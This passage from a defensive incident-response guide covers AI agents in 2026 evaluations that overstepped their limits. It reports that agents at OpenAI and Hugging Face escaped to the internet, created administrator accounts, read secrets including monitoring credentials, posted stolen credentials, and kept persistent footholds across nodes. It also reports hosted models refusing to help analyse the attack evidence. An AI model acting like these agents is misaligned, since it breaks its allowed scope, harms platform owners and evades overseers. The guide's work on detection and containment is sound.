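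Most importantly, an overreaching agent is a reason to stop similar runs, even those that have triggered no alerts, because other copies of the model may have the same impossible task and the same access. AISI stopped all related evaluations within an hour of its alert. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down every job using the family of research models involved, but found another version still running six days later.

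The team has more reason to act on outcomes when a credential has already left the job, because the credential is equally usable whatever the motive. METR needed six days, more than a thousand very long transcripts and access to OpenAI's researchers to reach a qualified answer about intent, and a responder cannot wait for that. Investigating intent matters more once the immediate access is gone and the team must decide which other runs are safe to continue. If the suspect job hosts an agent, the team should pause runs with the same model, task and access until it can rule out overreach. It should also keep looking for an outside intruder, because a hostile package can take over an agent's job like any other.

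## Escalating an alert, containing the job and testing the monitoring

An alert limits damage only if a person or an automatic control acts on it in time. OpenAI and Hugging Face both had useful warnings in the summer of 2026 but took hours or days to respond.

### Three alerts at OpenAI

| Alert | What responders did | What the agents did next |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June: a port sweep, which checks what services other machines offer | Traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and let the run continue | Ran their own code on the package mirror two days later |
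| 5 July: the package mirror had stopped working | Found that agents had administrator access, took the mirror offline, preserved its storage and revoked credentials | Returned to the internet on 8 July, the day after evaluations resumed |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC: unusual identity-related calls | Traced them to ExploitGym and began stopping runs at 17:37 | Read 956 secrets and gained root access on a node before the runs stopped |

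Stopping the run on 27 June might have prompted responders to check the mirror's accounts eight days sooner. It would not have undone the compromise, because agents had created two administrator accounts on the mirror the previous evening.

On 5 July, responders found the compromise while restoring the mirror after the outage. A quieter intruder might have stayed hidden for longer.

OpenAI also had warnings that did not reach the right people. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. The responders on 27 June also knew about the board, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not. Evaluations resumed before OpenAI understood what the board and the internet access meant.

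On 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs. OpenAI's timeline shows the agents stealing access tokens and reading the 956 secrets at about 14:43. The secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. A team should keep such credentials out of reach of the jobs it monitors. At 16:48 an agent created a new administrator account on the mirror, and responders did not delete it until 00:55 the next day.

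### Hugging Face's alert that paged nobody

Hatagale and *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* (TechTrenches) both report that Hugging Face's security system correlated the signals from the intrusion but did not alert the on-call team. Hatagale explains that the system failed to raise the alert's severity. noze agrees that the severity was not raised, but says the signals were never combined during the attack. Hugging Face's disclosure says that correlating the signals revealed the compromise, which fits Hatagale's account better.

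Hugging Face cut the agents' network access, and their activity ended at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, 46 hours after they first ran a command on a worker. None of these accounts gives the time of the correlated alert, so we cannot tell how much of that time a page would have saved. Most of the intrusion took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face says its new paging works "any day of the week".

A combined alert needs its own severity rating. If three signals are each rated low and the combined alert inherits that rating, it will wait in the same queue as the three separate ones.

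### Matching the response to the evidence

The following table is a starting point for a platform whose jobs have written profiles. In it, suspending a job means freezing its processes and blocking its network access. Kubernetes' own suspend setting instead terminates the job's pods, which would destroy evidence.

| What the monitoring shows | Response |
|---|---|
| One weak signal, such as a late metadata query or a new destination | Log it and keep it for correlation |
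| Two weak signals with no common cause, in a conversion job | Suspend the job and review it the same day |
| The same two signals in a training run | Restrict egress and page a person, who pauses the run unless they can clear it within 30 minutes |
| The same signals in many jobs that share a new image | Stop releasing the image and open one investigation |
| An outcome signal, such as a job's credential used from outside or any use of a decoy credential | Suspend the job, revoke the credential and page a person |
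| An agent acting outside its permitted targets | Stop every run with the same model, task and access, and page a person |
| An outcome signal in several unrelated jobs | Page a person, stop jobs of that type and isolate their nodes |
| A sensor or log that stops reporting | Page a person and send no new jobs to the affected nodes |

These rules would have stopped the ExploitGym runs after the port sweep of 27 June if the sweep had reached machines outside the agents' permitted targets. This conclusion relies on hindsight, so a team should test the rules on its own past alerts before relying on them.

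Someone also needs authority to carry out the response. The post-mortem Lee describes for SANS recommends giving each agent a named human owner and agreeing in advance who may shut it down. The on-call responder should be able to pause any run without first finding its owner, although restarting it can require the owner's agreement.

### The cost of stopping a good training run

Suppose that stopping a legitimate run costs C, and that stopping a compromised one prevents harm worth H. If we ignore other costs, stopping is worthwhile when the alert's precision is higher than:

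C ÷ (C + H)

If a training run uses 1,000 GPUs that cost $3 an hour each, a 30-minute pause wastes $1,500 of GPU time. If the pause makes the run crash, the work since the last saved copy of the model is also lost. With hourly copies, that is another 30 minutes on average, which brings the average total cost to $3,000.

If stopping a compromised run prevents $100,000 of harm, the precision threshold for a pause is 2.9%. In the earlier example of a platform with 20,000 jobs a day, a late metadata query alone had a precision of 0.9%, too low to justify a pause. Two signals that often had the same cause reached 3.5%, just above the threshold, and two independent signals reached 59%.

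The answer depends heavily on H. If the preventable harm were $1 million, the threshold would fall to 0.3%, and the late metadata query alone would be enough to justify a pause. A team can therefore reduce the need for pauses by limiting what a training run can access, because an intruder could steal much less through a run that can read only its own data than through one with access to every model the company owns.

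For a conversion job, the computing needs are tiny, and staff time is the main limit. Staff could not review every job with a late metadata query, so under the table's rules a single weak signal is only logged.

A large training run is awkward to freeze, because its workers exchange results constantly and may crash if one stops responding. It is usually better to start by blocking outbound traffic to everything except the run's own workers and storage, then let training continue while someone investigates. But an intruder must not be able to collect stolen data from that storage.

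There is little published evidence on what pauses cost. OpenAI says its security and alignment work after the incident, which included pausing training of its latest models, came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". It gives no figure, and pausing a research programme costs far more than pausing one run.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI now pages researchers and security engineers when its monitoring of models' reasoning detects dangerous behaviour. For the most severe alerts, it expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They therefore have to justify continuing, whereas on 27 June the run continued unless someone had a reason to stop it.

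If the same rule had applied to the alert at 12:03 on 19 July, and the page had gone out at once, responders would have paused the runs by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets.

Thirty minutes is still too long for some thefts. On 11 July, the agents posted Hugging Face's credentials to their message board 26 minutes after first reading them. In the breach that Sharma and Sedai reconstructed, credentials left the cluster in 86 seconds. Jobs should therefore stop automatically unless a mistaken stop would lose a lot of work, in which case a person should decide. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations when nobody answers a page quickly.

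The rule is part of a wider plan that OpenAI published on 26 August. The plan includes a common set of identity, network and control-plane records for all research systems, more sensors on the machines, and decoys. OpenAI is also developing a tool that can stop evaluations across the company by job, agent or task.

OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors for all reinforcement learning (training from rewards) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For its more capable Astra-class models, it requires them whenever the models use tools.

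The plan addresses the summer's failures, but several parts were unfinished when OpenAI described them, and it includes no false-alarm rates. The agent that got past OpenAI's DNS filtering in September showed that agents could still find gaps.

### Containing a job in the right order

A compromised job needs five steps, and the order matters:

1. **Cut egress.** Block the pod's access to the internet, the metadata service, the control plane and internal systems. If the intruder may control the node, isolate the whole node. Check that the new rule also closes existing connections, because some network rules affect only new ones.
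2. **Preserve evidence.** Copy the job's memory, running processes, open connections and temporary files, and take a copy of the node's disk. Store the copies where neither the job nor its node can change them.
3. **Revoke sessions.** Cancel the temporary credentials that the job or its node could have obtained, including any that someone is using elsewhere.
4. **Rotate secrets.** Replace every password and key that the intruder could have read. Replace signing keys before the tokens they sign, or the intruder can make new tokens.
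5. **Rebuild nodes.** Start again from a clean image, after closing the route the intruder used.

If the team revokes a credential while the job can still reach the metadata service, the intruder may request another. If it rotates secrets before isolating the pod, Kubernetes may deliver the new ones to the intruder.

The one exception to this order is a credential that someone is already using outside the platform, which the team should revoke at once without waiting for a disk copy. Two responders can work in parallel, one preserving evidence and the other revoking access.

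On 5 July, OpenAI acted in the same order, taking the mirror offline, preserving its storage and then revoking the agents' credentials. Deciding when it was safe to resume was harder. OpenAI had closed the route that gave agents administrator access, but it restarted evaluations without finding the separate flaw that soon let the agents back onto the internet.

Lee recommends rebuilding from clean images rather than trying to prove which machines are safe. He says Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure because it could not distinguish scattered benchmark code from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's access.

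### Why deleting the pod is not enough

Deleting a pod ends its processes, and its service-account token stops working about a minute later. Credentials from other systems can keep working for hours.

HiddenLayer found a working AWS session credential in one of the public repositories where the agents stored files. AWS issued it at 18:01:45 UTC on 11 July, and an agent posted it two to three hours later. It remained valid until 00:13 the next morning, so any visitor to the repository could have used it for at least three hours. Deleting the worker's pod at 18:05 would not have stopped the credential from working if the agent had already copied it.

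AWS cannot cancel a single temporary credential of this kind. Instead, an administrator can add a rule to the role to block every session issued before a chosen time. If the credential belongs to a node role, this also cuts off legitimate software on every node that uses the role until that software gets new credentials. Giving each type of job its own workload identity limits the disruption.

HiddenLayer also found a database credential alongside the AWS one. It had no expiry date, so it would keep working until someone replaced it, even if the team rebuilt every pod and node.

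Deleting pods may not stop the intruder's programs. Hatagale reports that the agents built a group of self-restarting programs across eleven nodes, and that compromised nodes fetched the agents' code again for each new container. Blocking one destination would not have helped much, because the agents had more than a hundred single-use addresses for commands and could switch to paste sites or public datasets.

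### Analysing the evidence with an open-weight model

After hosted models refused to analyse the agents' actions, Hugging Face did so on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. noze says the hosted models were Claude Opus and Fable, and that their safety filters treated analysing an attack like launching one.

The model, a compressed version of GLM-5.2, worked out how the agents had encoded their data and found the key in the agents' own logs. Even a local model needs to run in an isolated environment for this work, because the evidence contains instructions written by the agents.

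Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready before an incident, but says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Lee similarly warns that a process for requesting exceptions from a provider is no substitute for a model the team has already tested.

That preparation should include deciding which models company policy allows, so that the team does not have to settle the question while an intruder is still active. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face's choice of GLM-5.2, which comes from the Chinese company Z.ai, attracted even more attention than the intrusion.

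To test a model, the team can give it the logs of a past incident with known facts and count the credentials and events it misses or invents. The logs should include real attack commands, since a model that works well on tidy examples may refuse to analyse them. During an incident, an analyst should check important findings against the original records. According to Lee, the Hugging Face evidence was full of agents' monologues, which can be wrong about what the agents did.

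### Testing with harmless jobs

Monitoring can fail without anyone noticing. A sensor may stop sending events, or a software update may rename a field that a rule depends on. The security newsletter tl;dr sec describes an approach in which teams set reliability targets for their security controls and inject artificial events to catch such failures.

A processing platform can test its monitoring with jobs that behave suspiciously but cannot cause harm. These jobs should run in a test cluster with no real secrets and no route to production. The cluster needs the same images and sensors as production, and its alerts should go through the same system to the same on-call staff.

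| Harmless test job | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Reads a decoy Secret | An alert that names the job |
| Tries a decoy cloud key from an outside address | A page, and automatic revocation if the platform supports it |
| Requests node-role credentials and discards them | A logged signal, or an alert if the cluster blocks such requests |
| Installs an empty package that is not in its lock file, then contacts a test server the team owns | A combined alert for both events |
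| Asks to create a privileged pod | A refusal by the admission policy, and an alert |
| Converts an ordinary dataset | No alert |

Tests of the monitoring should use a fixed script that imitates an overreaching agent. A real agent might behave differently each time or escape the test cluster, as OpenAI's agents did.

Some tests should run at night and at weekends without warning to the on-call team. A private schedule would let responders confirm a test once they have started to investigate. The test job should not have a name like "alert-test", because people and triage models will learn to dismiss it.

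The tests should cover containment as well as detection. The team should try to use a test credential after revoking it. It should also count any runs still active after stopping a group of test runs, because OpenAI at first missed one version of its research model in July.

Hatagale suggests replaying the July intrusion in an instrumented environment and noting which action first triggers each control. This is a more varied test than a few scripted jobs, but it covers only one intrusion, and a team that tunes its rules to the replay may miss a different one. The team also needs to run ordinary jobs alongside the replay to see whether the rules flag those too.

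### Measuring whether the monitoring works

| Measure | How to calculate it | A reasonable first target |
|---|---|---|
| Signals caught | Test events that raised the right alert, divided by all test events | Every outcome signal and 90% of weak signals |
| Time to page | Time from the test event to the page | Ten minutes or less in 95% of tests |
| Time to containment | Time from the test event until the test credential stops working | 30 minutes or less |
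| False alarms per thousand jobs | Alerts on legitimate production jobs, divided by the number of those jobs, times 1,000 | 0.01 or less for rules that page a person |

These targets are judgments rather than published standards. A page within ten minutes would have left Hugging Face 16 minutes to revoke its credentials before the credentials reached the message board on 11 July. Only a preventive control or an automatic response could have stopped the 86-second breach.

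Another way to measure time is to count the intruder's actions, as Hatagale proposes. On 11 July, the agents averaged about 53 actions every ten minutes.

A small number of tests gives only a rough estimate of the share of signals the monitoring catches. If it catches all of 20 test events, the true rate could still be as low as 86% (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is at least 95%, at the same confidence, would take 59 successes in a row. The tests also need to vary, because repeating the exact conditions in a rule shows only that the rule still runs.

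The team cannot measure false alarms on the test cluster, which lacks the variety of real work. It can estimate them by running a new rule silently on production jobs for two weeks, which covers 280,000 jobs on the example platform. A rule that alerts on a late metadata query would produce 10 false alarms per thousand jobs, compared with 0.05 for a rule that requires two independent signals and 0.01 for one that detects a job's credential being used from outside. An on-call team can handle a rate of 0.01 per thousand.

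The team should record time to page in stages: how long the log took to arrive, how long the rule took to run, and how long the alert waited before someone received it. Hugging Face's problem in July was in the last stage, so faster sensors would not have fixed it.
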